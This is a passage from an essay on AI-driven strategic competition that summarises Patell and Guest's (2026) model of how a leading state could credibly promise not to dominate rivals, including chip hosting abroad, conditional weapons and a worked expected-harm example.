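Fear of sabotage might still help keep some people in charge. A military that expects an enemy to corrupt its AI has a selfish reason to train officers who can command without it, just as the US Navy resumed teaching navigation by the stars. This training would preserve the skills needed to take decisions back from AI, but not necessarily citizens' power to make their government do so.

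### Whether a winner could promise restraint

A leading state that fears an attack by its rivals could try to reassure them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They focus on the development race and aim to avert a preventive war. Such a promise would also matter to a state that hoped to win the race and then relax, because it could not relax while its rivals were preparing to attack.

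In their model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Spending money in advance to show good intentions doesn't work, because an aggressive leader has even more to gain from being left alone and would spend the money too. A promise works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive leader could gain by domination. The rival then doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces, because neither kind would break the promise.

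Such a penalty is hard to arrange. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and other governments might no longer be able to punish that country. American voters might not mind if their president broke a promise to a foreign enemy. An election might also replace the government, or overwhelming power might change what its members wanted.

Patell and Guest suggest remedies that they regard as speculative and far outside present policy. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that would fire only after an enemy had attacked, or systems that would disable important American assets after an American first strike.

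The last two ideas could lead to a loss of human control similar to that in the delegation race, because a weapon that decides for itself whether an attack has begun takes that decision away from officers and ministers. The strongest guarantee that a state will not dominate its neighbours may therefore require it to delegate one of its most important decisions. A simpler lock, such as a missile that shuts down outside a fixed area, would leave people more control and be harder to deceive.

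Laws can restrain a leader without giving AI the decision, but lawmakers have to write them to cover the use of machines. A 2014 American bill would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or seem likely to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an attack by AI systems might involve no human troops and end much sooner.

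Reassurance does not have to be perfect to prevent a war, and it is easier when rivals are uncertain whether the United States would gain a decisive advantage. In an invented example, a rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then abuse it. If abuse would do the rival 100 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 15, the expected harm from waiting is 21, so the rival attacks. Modest reassurance that lowered the chance of abuse to 35 per cent would reduce the expected harm to just under 15, and the rival would wait. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the chance of abuse would have to fall below 15 per cent.

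Rivals may also be easier to reassure if they expect to catch up eventually, because the promise then has to hold for only a few years. But once they catch up, slow decisions become dangerous again, so victory would offer only a temporary way out of the delegation race. To return decisions to its officials permanently, the winner would have to stop other states from catching up and convince them that it would still leave them alone.
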